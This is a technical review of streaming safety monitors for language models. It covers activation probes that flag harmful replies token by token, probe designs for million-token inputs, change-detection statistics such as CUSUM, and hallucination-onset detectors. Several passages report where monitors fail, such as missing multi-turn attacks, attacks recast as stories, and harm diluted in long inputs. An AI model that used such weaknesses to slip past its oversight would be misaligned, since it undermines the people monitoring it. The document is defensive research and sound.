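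However, the method gives the probe no information about where harm begins. If many harmful exchanges in the training data start with the same jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get around the model's safeguards), the probe could learn to give its highest score to the jailbreak instead of the harmful reply. That may be useful for blocking attacks, but the score would then predict harm from the prompt rather than mark where it begins in the reply.

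The softmax probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested are similar, but they pool the logits first and compute one loss for the whole input. In the three-position example, the loss for a harmful exchange is nearly the same, 0.05 instead of 0.06. The Anthropic version keeps a separate prediction at every position, which a streaming monitor needs.

The moving average used during generation stores one number, while a sliding window stores the last 16 scores. Setting $\alpha \approx 0.12$ would give past tokens the same average age in the moving average as in a 16-token window. The researchers did not try a moving average in training, because the sliding window performed well and was easy to implement.

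### What the ablation found

To test each part of the method, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained versions of the probe without smoothing, without softmax weights, or without either. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information from a model. They set each probe's threshold at a level that would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

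Adding either smoothing or softmax weights reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it further. Results were best with a window of around 16 tokens and worse with much shorter or much longer ones. The full probe, which read all layers, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. However, the full probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

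The researchers compared their loss with one based on the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{j \le t} \sigma(\bar z_j)$$

Training the probe on the highest score so far matches how a streaming monitor works, because the monitor stops the reply at the first score above the threshold. But each prediction then trains the probe only through the position with the highest score, which can make learning difficult. Another version started with ordinary token scores and gradually switched to the highest score so far. Both versions did worse than the softmax-weighted loss with smoothing.

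The test counted an attack as blocked if the probe fired at any point, even if part of a harmful answer had already appeared. The researchers note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. The ablation therefore shows which training method detects more attacks, but not which detects them sooner. It also used recorded attacks rather than new ones aimed at each version of the probe.

### Gemini probes on very long inputs

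Google DeepMind encountered a more extreme version of the same dilution problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data had about 3,200 examples and no long inputs. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, a harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

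Rules that average over the entire input adapt badly to this change in length. In the earlier softmax example, 20 high-scoring tokens carried 78% of the weight in a 1,000-token text, but with the same token scores they would carry only 0.3% in a million-token text. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but each additional harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues first use a small neural network to transform each activation $h_j$ into a vector $y_j$. Their MultiMax probe then takes the highest value separately for each head $k$ and adds up the results:

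$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

Adding harmless text to a prompt can't lower this score unless it also changes the activations of the original tokens. Another design applies attention pooling within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. For one head, the value of the window that ends at token $t$ is

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j} (v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

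Here a single suspicious token matters less if its neighbours score low and have similar attention weights. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It found the MultiMax idea early, and its final design uses both the highest and the lowest value over the tokens.

The table shows error rates per prompt for several probes, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted text classifier for comparison.

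| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, full mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
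| Final AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The ordinary attention probe performed well on short attacks but missed most of the long ones. The paper introduces MultiMax to address attention probes "overtriggering" on long contexts, which is the opposite problem. MultiMax almost eliminated the misses but produced many more false alarms. The rolling window kept both error rates low, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

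Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, which shows that attention pooling can handle them with suitable data. But this increased the training cost 22-fold, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

Each probe in the table is the best of 100 training runs, chosen on separate validation data. When the researchers repeatedly resampled these runs, the rolling-window probe still did better than the ordinary attention probe, but not clearly better or worse than the AlphaEvolve design. No method was best on every test. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

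A single overall error figure can hide such failures. The researchers calculated theirs by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The linear probe with a full mean had an error of 6.2%, compared with 8.6% for the moving average, even though it missed nearly every long attack.

### Computing attention pooling one token at a time

The weights in attention pooling add up to 1, so each new token changes the weights of all earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that an online monitor can still update the result without storing earlier activations. For each head, it keeps the current result $A_t$ and the sum of the unnormalised weights $Z_t$. When a new token arrives, it computes

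$$Z_t = Z_{t-1} + e^{q \cdot y_t}, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot y_t}}{Z_t}, \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v \cdot y_t - A_{t-1})$$

Suppose $A_{t-1} = 0.1$ and $Z_{t-1} = 10$, and the new token has an unnormalised weight of 30 and a value of 0.9. Then $\beta_t = 30/40 = 0.75$, and the result rises to $0.1 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.7$. The software stores the logarithm of $Z_t$ because the sum can become too large for the computer to represent.

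The update resembles an exponential moving average whose $\alpha$ changes at every token. If all tokens have equal weight, $\beta_t = 1/t$ and the result is the running mean. After a million such tokens, the next one moves the mean by only about a millionth of the difference between its value and the mean. The update makes attention pooling efficient without making it more sensitive to a short passage late in a long text.

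The method works because $q$ stays fixed after training. If $q$ depended on the newest token, the monitor would have to recalculate every earlier weight. The rolling-window probe can also run online if the software keeps the last ten weights and values for each head and the highest result so far.

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on complete inputs, including conversations with several messages. They did not test whether any of the probes could flag a response partway through.

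### Training with and without token labels

With token labels, developers can train a detector directly on where harm begins. To avoid the cost of these labels, Fang and colleagues designed NExT-Guard to find informative token signals using labels for whole samples. Their main version reads the activations of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a separate safety model that normally judges finished text, rather than those of the model writing the reply.

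The method divides these activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. For each sample, it takes the highest activation of every feature over all tokens. It then scores feature $j$ by how well these maximums separate unsafe from safe samples:

$$d_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's maximums in each group. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest $d_j$. During generation, the risk score at token $t$ is the sum of their activations $a_{t,j}$, weighted by $d_j$:

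$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{32} d_j\, a_{t,j}$$

The monitor stops the reply when $c_t$ exceeds a threshold, so it does not need to store earlier scores. If one feature peaks at token 10 and another at token 200, both peaks can help identify the sample as unsafe during feature selection, but the online score never adds them together. A running maximum for each feature, like the one Chrabąszcz and colleagues use for their probe, would combine them.

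Fang and colleagues compared NExT-Guard with five streaming guards trained on token labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged samples that were unsafe with the share of unsafe samples that were flagged. On a 100-point scale, NExT-Guard averaged 90.8 for prompts and 84.3 for responses. The best averages among the other guards were 84.4 for prompts and 77.0 for responses.

NExT-Guard's higher average for responses comes almost entirely from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best token-trained guard scored 63.7. It scored lower than that guard on BeaverTails (81.2 versus 84.6), and the two were nearly equal on Aegis2.0. The systems also differed in their underlying models and training data. The comparison therefore shows that a guard can perform well without token labels, but not that such labels make a guard worse.

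A variant of NExT-Guard creates its own token labels. It selects three features that often appear in unsafe responses and labels a token unsafe if one of them is active and the response is unsafe. A classifier then learns from these labels using 10,000 features. The classifier averaged 90.4 for prompts and 82.0 for responses, so the extra step gave no improvement. The labels also don't solve the problem of shared prefixes, because a word like "overdose" can still get different labels in the two replies.

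To study alarm timing, people marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses whose harmful passages were easy to locate. The positions of NExT-Guard's first alarms were distributed similarly to these marks, while two guards trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to raise alarms earlier. Fang and colleagues interpret the early alarms as overreactions to keywords.

But similar distributions do not show that alarms came at the right point in each reply, because an alarm that came too early in one reply and one that came too late in another could cancel out. All 300 replies contained unsafe passages, so an early alarm would have stopped each of them before the harm appeared. Finding out whether such alarms are useful predictions or reactions to keywords would require measuring how often the same guards stop harmless replies with similar openings.

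## How quickly an alarm can follow a change

Lowering a monitor's threshold makes its alarms come sooner but also causes more false ones. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the field to factory quality control, where inspectors took successive measurements to detect when a process went wrong. For a language model, the measurements are token scores, and the change is the start of the behaviour to be detected.

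### Stopping rules, run length and delay

Let $\nu$ be the onset and $X_t$ what the monitor observes at token $t$, such as a probe score. The observations follow a distribution $f_0$ before the onset and $f_1$ from the onset onward. The monitor raises its alarm at token $a$. The rule for choosing $a$ is a stopping rule if the decision to stop at token $t$ depends only on $X_1, \dots, X_t$. An online monitor that ends a reply at its first alarm therefore follows a stopping rule.

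Two averages describe a stopping rule:

$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[a], \qquad \text{delay} = \mathbb{E}_\nu[a - \nu \mid a \ge \nu]$$

The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of tokens before a false alarm when no change occurs. Its inverse is the false-alarm rate per token. The delay is measured only in cases where the monitor raised no false alarm before the change began.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms with random numbers whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the detector raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

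### False alarms over a whole reply

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If each harmless token has a probability of 0.001 of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

To keep the false alarm rate at 1% per transcript, the service would need a rate of about 0.00001 per token, or an average run length (ARL) of about 100,000 tokens.

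Neighbouring tokens usually have correlated scores, which tends to reduce the number of transcripts with false alarms. Suppose the tokens in a 1,000-token reply come in blocks of ten, and all tokens in a block trigger alarms together. The rate per token is still 0.001, but the reply has only 100 independent chances of a false alarm, so the probability of at least one falls to 9.5%. If all 1,000 tokens behaved as one block, it would be 0.1%. The average number of flagged tokens per reply is 1 in every case, so the rate per token does not determine the rate per transcript, which developers have to measure on whole harmless replies.

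When they know only the ARL, they can use an approximation. Xie and colleagues explain that with a high threshold, the time to the first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. For a harmless reply of $n$ tokens,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \approx 1 - e^{-n/\text{ARL}}$$

An ARL of 100, which means a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, would interrupt about 70% of harmless 120-token replies. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes an alternative criterion that limits the probability of a false alarm within a window of fixed length. This criterion is better suited to a service whose replies have a limited length.

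### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence that a change has happened. The evidence from one observation is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_t = \ln \frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)}$$

This is positive when the observation is more likely after the change than before it. If the onset were token $k$, the total evidence for a change by token $t$ would be $\ell_k + \dots + \ell_t$. The onset is unknown, so CUSUM uses the value of $k$ that gives the largest total, with zero standing for no change so far:

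$$W_t = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{1 \le k \le t} \sum_{i=k}^{t} \ell_i\Big)$$

Every sum in this expression includes $\ell_t$. The rest of the best sum is the best total up to the previous token, or zero if the change starts at $t$. This gives the recursion

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The monitor raises the alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $c$, and it needs to store only one number. Because $\ell_t$ is negative on average before the change, $W_t$ keeps returning to zero until the change occurs, then tends to rise. Without the reset at zero, a long harmless opening would build up a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

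The signal from the earlier example fires with probability 0.8 on harmful tokens and 0.2 on harmless ones. Each firing adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and each token without a firing subtracts the same amount. For the signals 0, 1, 1, 1, the CUSUM values are 0, 1.39, 2.77 and 4.16. With a threshold of 5, the monitor would need one more firing to raise an alarm.

A calibrated probe can supply the ratio if developers correct for the share of harmful tokens in its training data. If this share is $\pi$ and the probe's score is $s_t$, Bayes' rule gives

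$$\ell_t = \ln \frac{s_t}{1 - s_t} - \ln \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.04$, a score of 0.2 means the activation is six times as likely on a harmful token as on a harmless one. The token therefore adds 1.79 to the CUSUM, even though it is probably harmless according to the probe.

If developers know the probability of onset at each token, they can instead raise the alarm when the filtered probability that the change has begun reaches a threshold. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that this rule, from Albert Shiryaev, gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. CUSUM does not require the onset probabilities.

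### Lorden's lower bound

The statistician Gary Lorden derived a limit on how fast any stopping rule can be. If its ARL must be at least $\gamma$, then

$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}\,(1 + o(1)), \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\ln \frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence from one observation after the change, measured in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The term $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ grows. CUSUM needs a threshold of roughly $\ln \gamma$ to meet the false-alarm requirement. After the change, its statistic rises by $D$ per token on average, so it takes about $\ln \gamma / D$ tokens to reach the threshold.

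The delay in this bound is the worst case over all onsets and all observations before them. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this kind, in 1971, and with proving that CUSUM approaches the bound as $\gamma$ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every $\gamma$.

With $D = 3.5$ nats and an ARL of 100, the formula gives a bound of $\ln 100 / 3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens. Raising the ARL to 10,000 only doubles the bound to about 2.6 tokens, because it grows with the logarithm of the ARL. Halving $D$ would also double the bound.

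Such small values need caution, because the formula is accurate only for long delays. In the example with the noisy signal, $D$ is 0.83 nats. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 has an ARL of 560 tokens and, starting from zero when harm begins, takes an average of 6.1 harmful tokens to raise the alarm. The formula gives a minimum of $\ln 560 / 0.83 \approx 7.6$ tokens, which is too high because it leaves out a correction of about 1.5 tokens. This correction stays nearly constant as the threshold rises, so it hardly matters for a delay of 100 tokens, but it is larger than the whole 1.3-token bound.

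The counting convention also matters at this scale, because Lorden counted an alarm at the onset token as a delay of one, while Xie and colleagues count it as zero.

### Where the guarantees fail

CUSUM's guarantees require the correct likelihood ratio. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) studies a detector that applies CUSUM to the entropy of a model's next-token distribution. Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that the detector's score is not a log-likelihood ratio and that successive tokens depend strongly on one another. The detector therefore has no optimality guarantee for its delay or false-alarm rate.

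Both problems can affect activation probes, whose neighbouring scores may only repeat the same evidence.

CUSUM can in principle still work on dependent data. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to such data by replacing each likelihood ratio with a conditional one, which measures only what an observation adds to those before it. After the change, the average of these ratios must converge quickly enough to a constant $I$, which then replaces $D$ in the bound. For the related problem of sequential testing, Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Change, dependence, and discovery* that convergence alone does not guarantee even a finite average waiting time. A probe trained on single activations does not supply the conditional ratios, and a short reply may end before any average converges.

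The classical theory also assumes that the change lasts. If harmful content takes up only ten tokens, an alarm after 15 tokens comes too late to stop any of it. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that minimising the average delay may be the wrong goal when a late alarm counts as a miss. An alternative is to maximise the probability of an alarm while the change is present.

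### Detecting the onset of hallucinations

In a June 2026 preprint, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin applied this theory to hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. The test set had 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination. Roughly 4% of its approximately 341,000 tokens were hallucinated.

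The detectors read 33 features per token: text statistics, the probabilities that the generating model gave its tokens, and the output of a natural-language inference model, which judges whether one text supports another. None of the features were activations, so the delays below were not measured on activation probes.

Itkin compared these detectors:

- a logistic regression that scores each token separately, as a linear baseline
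- gradient-boosted decision trees, a nonlinear method that also scores each token separately
- a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at each token and so can use earlier features
- a CUSUM that models each feature as an independent bell curve before and after the onset

Itkin used the recurrent network's score both as a direct alarm and as the input to a CUSUM. For the CUSUM, Itkin subtracted the midpoint between the average log-odds on hallucinated tokens and on faithful tokens, so that the sum tends to fall before the hallucination begins and rise afterward. Itkin also trained a version of the network on sequences with their tokens in random order.

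The table shows each detector's average delay in tokens for the onsets it caught, with the share of onsets caught in brackets. Within each column, all detectors have the same ARL on hallucination-free answers.

| Detector | ARL 50 | ARL 100 | ARL 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear, each token separately | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
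| Recurrent, direct threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Recurrent with CUSUM, trained on shuffled tokens | 15.3 (17%) | 15.6 (21%) | 15.2 (29%) |

The bell-curve CUSUM took about 41 tokens to raise an alarm, longer than the linear baseline. It added evidence by the right rule but used the wrong likelihood ratio.

### Misses and early alarms

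The delay of 11.5 tokens excludes about three quarters of the onsets. Itkin therefore also averaged the delay over all answers with a hallucination, counting each miss as the number of tokens left after the onset. At an ARL of 100, this average was 56 to 66 tokens.

An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss in this calculation. That helps explain why the recurrent CUSUM caught more onsets as its threshold rose, from 19% at an ARL of 50 to 32% at 200. A higher threshold can't make a detector more sensitive, but it can prevent false alarms that would end the test before the onset. The low recall at an ARL of 100 may therefore be partly due to early alarms.

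Itkin says this setting has a low false-alarm rate, but the rate is low only per token. The average test answer has about 126 tokens, so by the exponential approximation roughly 70% of hallucination-free answers would trigger an alarm. The true share would be lower if false alarms cluster in a few answers. Itkin estimates that limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a per-token rate about 100 times lower.

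At an ARL of 100, even random alarms would catch many onsets. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens before the onset and 80 from the onset to the end, and a monitor raises an alarm at each token with probability 0.01. It would catch about 30% of onsets with an average delay of 34 tokens:

$$0.99^{60} \times (1 - 0.99^{80}) \approx 0.30$$

The linear baseline caught 31% with a delay of 30.8 tokens, so it may have done little better than chance. The actual positions of the onsets would change this estimate, and Itkin's comparison includes no random baseline. The shorter delays of the nonlinear and recurrent detectors are harder to explain by chance.

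### What made the detectors faster

Going from the linear baseline to the recurrent CUSUM reduced the delay by 19.3 tokens. Itkin divided this gain into three steps:

| Change | Delay before and after | Tokens saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear instead of linear token score | 30.8 to 17.9 | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
| CUSUM added to the nonlinear score | 17.9 to 13.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
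| Recurrent instead of separate token scores | 13.4 to 11.5 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

Two thirds of the gain came from a better score for each token, and about a quarter from adding up evidence. The recurrent network's contribution could be due to chance, because when Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, it saved $0.9 \pm 1.6$ tokens, compared with $3.4 \pm 0.7$ for CUSUM.

These steps compare delays on different sets of answers, because each detector caught different onsets. The nonlinear detector caught 40% of onsets and the recurrent CUSUM caught 24%. If the additional onsets were harder to detect, they would have raised the nonlinear detector's average delay. Some of the apparent gain in speed may therefore come from catching fewer onsets.

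*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks detected hallucinated tokens from activations significantly better than linear probes did. This also supports using nonlinear token scores, although the results cover detection performance, not delay.

### The gap to the bound

Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5 nats, which gives the bound of 1.3 tokens. The recurrent CUSUM took about nine times as long as this bound, even counting only the onsets it caught. To find out why, Itkin derived the delay for a CUSUM that adds up any score $Y$, not necessarily the correct likelihood ratio.

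After the onset, the sum rises by $\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ per token on average, so it reaches the threshold $c$ after about $c / \mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ tokens. Before the onset the sum tends to fall, and false alarms come from rare runs of high scores. Their frequency depends on the positive number $\omega$ that solves $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\omega Y}] = 1$, and the ARL is about $e^{\omega c}$. Together these give

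$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \text{ARL}}{I}, \qquad I = \omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y] \le D$$

$I$ measures how much of the available evidence the score uses. It equals $D$ only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, up to a change of scale or offset. For the recurrent network, $\omega$ was 0.95 and the average increase was 0.82, so $I$ was 0.78 nats. The formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, 4.5 times the bound. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens, about twice the prediction, and Itkin attributes the difference to the texts being short.

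Recalibrating the score did little to close the gap. Multiplying the score by a constant leaves $I$ unchanged, because $\omega$ falls in the same proportion as the average increase rises. A more flexible recalibration raised $I$ by only 12%.

Itkin also added features that compared each sentence with five new samples from the generating model. These provided an estimated 0.83 nats of additional evidence but did not make the detector faster. They would also be hard to use online, because a whole sentence cannot be scored at its first token.

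### Testing the assumptions

The formula for the delay assumes that scores at different tokens are independent, which was clearly false here. On faithful text, the recurrent network's scores at adjacent tokens had a correlation of 0.94, and the correlation lasted for about 22 tokens. The standard correction for correlated scores predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, which is the length of an average answer and 11 times the observed delay. But this correction applies only when detection takes much longer than the correlation lasts. Neither formula describes such short texts well, so splitting the gap into factors of 4.5 and 2 is only a rough guide.

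Itkin's estimate of $D$ also assumes that each feature follows a separate bell curve, the same model that made a poor CUSUM. A method that assumes no particular shape gave 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens, so this assumption makes little difference. Repeated information is a larger concern, because some features cover several tokens. Each new token therefore adds less evidence than $D$ implies, and the true minimum delay is probably longer.

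Itkin fitted a two-state Markov chain to the human labels to describe how hallucinations start and end. A faithful token was followed by a hallucinated one with probability 0.0044, and a hallucinated token by another with probability 0.907. In this model, the average hallucinated passage has about 11 tokens. Itkin considers that long enough for the theory of lasting changes to apply, but only about a third of such passages continue beyond 11 tokens. A typical alarm from the recurrent CUSUM would therefore come after the passage has ended, too late to prevent that hallucination, though it could still prevent a later one.

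Itkin suggests that features from inside the language model might separate faithful and hallucinated tokens better, but the preprint does not test this. The "hidden state" that one detector reads belongs to the small recurrent network, not to the language model that wrote the answer.

### Which token reveals a hallucination

The best stopping rule depends on how the evidence is spread over a hallucinated passage. Snel and Oh (2025) studied this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth answers from four models. They used the models' output scores for each possible next token, not activations, to calculate measures such as entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible.

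Entropy had an AUROC of almost 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. This makes sense if the model spreads probability over many names at the first token, but the rest of the name is easy to predict once it has begun. The first-token result varied widely between answers.

An AUROC of 0.8 is still weak for an alarm. If the entropy values of faithful and first hallucinated tokens followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% per token would catch only 13% of the first hallucinated tokens. Later tokens would add little evidence for CUSUM to accumulate, so a simpler rule, the Shewhart chart, may work better. It tests only the current observation, and Xie and colleagues report that it gives the highest probability of an alarm exactly at the onset for a given false-alarm rate.

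Snel and Oh suggest that activations may show the difference between first and later tokens more strongly, but leave this to future work. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. A Claude model with web search labelled each entity as supported or not, and every token in an entity received the same label. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels.

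Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", where only the final "02" may be wrong. A label that covers the whole phrase places the onset at "born". If the phrase has four tokens, an alarm at "02" comes three tokens after the labeled onset but has no delay relative to the actual error. Differences of a few tokens between detectors can therefore depend on how the annotators marked the passages.

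During training, Obeso and colleagues gradually switched from using individual token scores to using the highest score in each entity, so that the probe could respond mainly to the revealing token. The probe then needed to give only one token in an invented entity a high score, but it still had to give every token in a supported entity a low score.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and found 65% of invented entities at a false-positive rate of 10% per entity. A version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90 and 72%. These additions can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty to limit the change. The best uncertainty-based baseline had an AUROC of 0.71.

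The false-positive rate again depends on whether it is counted per entity or per reply. If a reply has 20 supported entities and errors are independent, a rate of 10% per entity gives at least one false alarm in 88% of such replies. The test also ignored high scores outside the labelled entities, though these would interrupt a real reply too. Obeso and colleagues did not measure the delay between onset and alarm.

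A probe that reads a single position may work better partway through a reply than at the end. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that activations at the last token often contain noise from repetition or off-topic text, and that reading the last token of the first sentence gave a higher AUROC. An online detector could use that position as soon as the first sentence ends, while an offline detector can avoid the problem by combining several positions.

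Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping replies during generation. On short factual questions, their software replaced the answer with a statement like "I don't know" as soon as any token score crossed a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but thresholds low enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for services whose users expect accurate and helpful answers.

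## Unfinished and finished responses compared in experiments

Developers of several recent safety systems report that their detectors classify an unfinished reply almost as well as a finished one. But in most of the experiments, something besides the length of the reply also changed between the two tests, so the results don't measure the value of the missing text.

### A fair comparison

A fair test runs the same classifier on the same replies, keeps the false-alarm rate per transcript constant, and varies only how much of each reply the classifier can see. Let $A_i$ be the combined score after token $i$, and suppose the monitor sees the first $t$ tokens. The share of harmful replies it catches is

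$$D_\alpha(t) = P\Big(\max_{i \le t} A_i \ge \tau_t \,\Big|\, \text{harmful}\Big), \qquad P\Big(\max_{i \le t} A_i \ge \tau_t \,\Big|\, \text{harmless}\Big) = \alpha$$

The second equation sets the threshold $\tau_t$ so that the monitor stops the same share $\alpha$ of harmless replies at every $t$. A monitor that checks more tokens has more chances to fire, so with a fixed threshold it would stop more harmless replies as $t$ grows. Suppose a monitor with a fixed threshold catches 70% of harmful replies and stops 1% of harmless ones within 50 tokens, and that these figures rise to 90% and 4% by the end of the reply. If a stricter threshold brings the final figures to 82% and 1%, then checking the later text raises the share of harmful replies caught by 12 percentage points, rather than the 20 measured with the fixed threshold.

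A classifier used for online monitoring needs training on unfinished replies, and its scores must not depend on later text. For example, dividing each token's score by the highest score in the reply uses information that isn't available until the reply is finished. Some tests count an alarm at the last token as a full success, or use only replies written in advance.

None of the comparisons below meets all these conditions, and many do not involve activations. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate model that reads text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group, 2026) describes SingProbe, which reads the activations of the model it protects.

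| System | What it reads | When it gives a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Text, with a separate model | After every token |
| Qwen3Guard | Text, with a separate model | After every token or at the end, depending on the version |
| SentGuard | Text, with a separate model | After every sentence |
| FreoStream | Text, with a separate model | After every token, with a second check before it blocks |
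| TRACE | The protected model's activations | After every token |
| PGuard | The protected model's activations | After every token or every few tokens |
| SingProbe | The protected model's activations | After every token |

### More chances for a false alarm

Li and colleagues came closest to using the same classifier on the same texts. They trained classifiers on finished replies, then applied them to finished replies and to every prefix as a reply grew. In the prefix test, a reply counted as harmful once $k$ tokens had scored at least $\theta$. The table gives the share of harmful replies caught, then the share of harmless replies flagged.

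| Base model | Finished reply | Same classifier on prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.5% / 3.2% | 90.6% / 12.4% | 95.2% / 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.3% / 1.9% | 98.7% / 20.8% | 98.0% / 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% / 6.7% | 98.4% / 36.8% | 97.2% / 2.3% |

With the two larger models, the classifiers caught more harmful replies when run on prefixes than on finished replies, but they also raised many more false alarms. The false-alarm rates differ too much for this comparison to show how much the later text helps. Li and colleagues chose the $\theta$ and $k$ with the best F1, but for these two classifiers those were 0.9 and 10, the highest values they tried, so stricter settings might have worked better.

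On prefixes, the 7B classifier performed much like a simple rule that flags every reply to a harmful request. In FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for training and testing, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful replies and 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones were responses to harmful requests. The rule would therefore catch 98.8% of the harmful replies and wrongly flag 37.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier caught 98.4% and wrongly flagged 36.8%. It may have judged short prefixes mainly by the user's request, or by opening words that revealed the request.

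Detectors that read activations can also raise more false alarms when they judge unfinished replies. *TRACE* tests Kelp, an earlier detector of this type, on replies from three models and two datasets. In all six tests, Kelp's false-alarm rate was higher when an alarm at any token counted than when only its verdict on the finished reply counted. For Qwen3-8B on the WildGuard data, the rate rose from 2.6% to 7.5%, and F1 fell from 0.839 to 0.803.

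TRACE's own F1 differed by at most 0.014 between its streaming and finished-reply verdicts, with similar false-alarm rates. But this doesn't show that it needs little text. TRACE estimates a hazard $q_i$ at each token and combines these into a risk:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1 - q_i)$$

Since this risk never decreases, the streaming test gives the same results as testing $R_T$ at the end. It compares two outputs of one network on the same finished replies.

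The formula also makes false alarms more likely in long replies. A hazard of 0.001 at every token would bring the risk to 0.5 after about 693 tokens. On S-Eval, one of the two datasets, most of TRACE's false alarms were in the longest fifth of replies, although the same was true of Kelp.

### Training on unfinished replies

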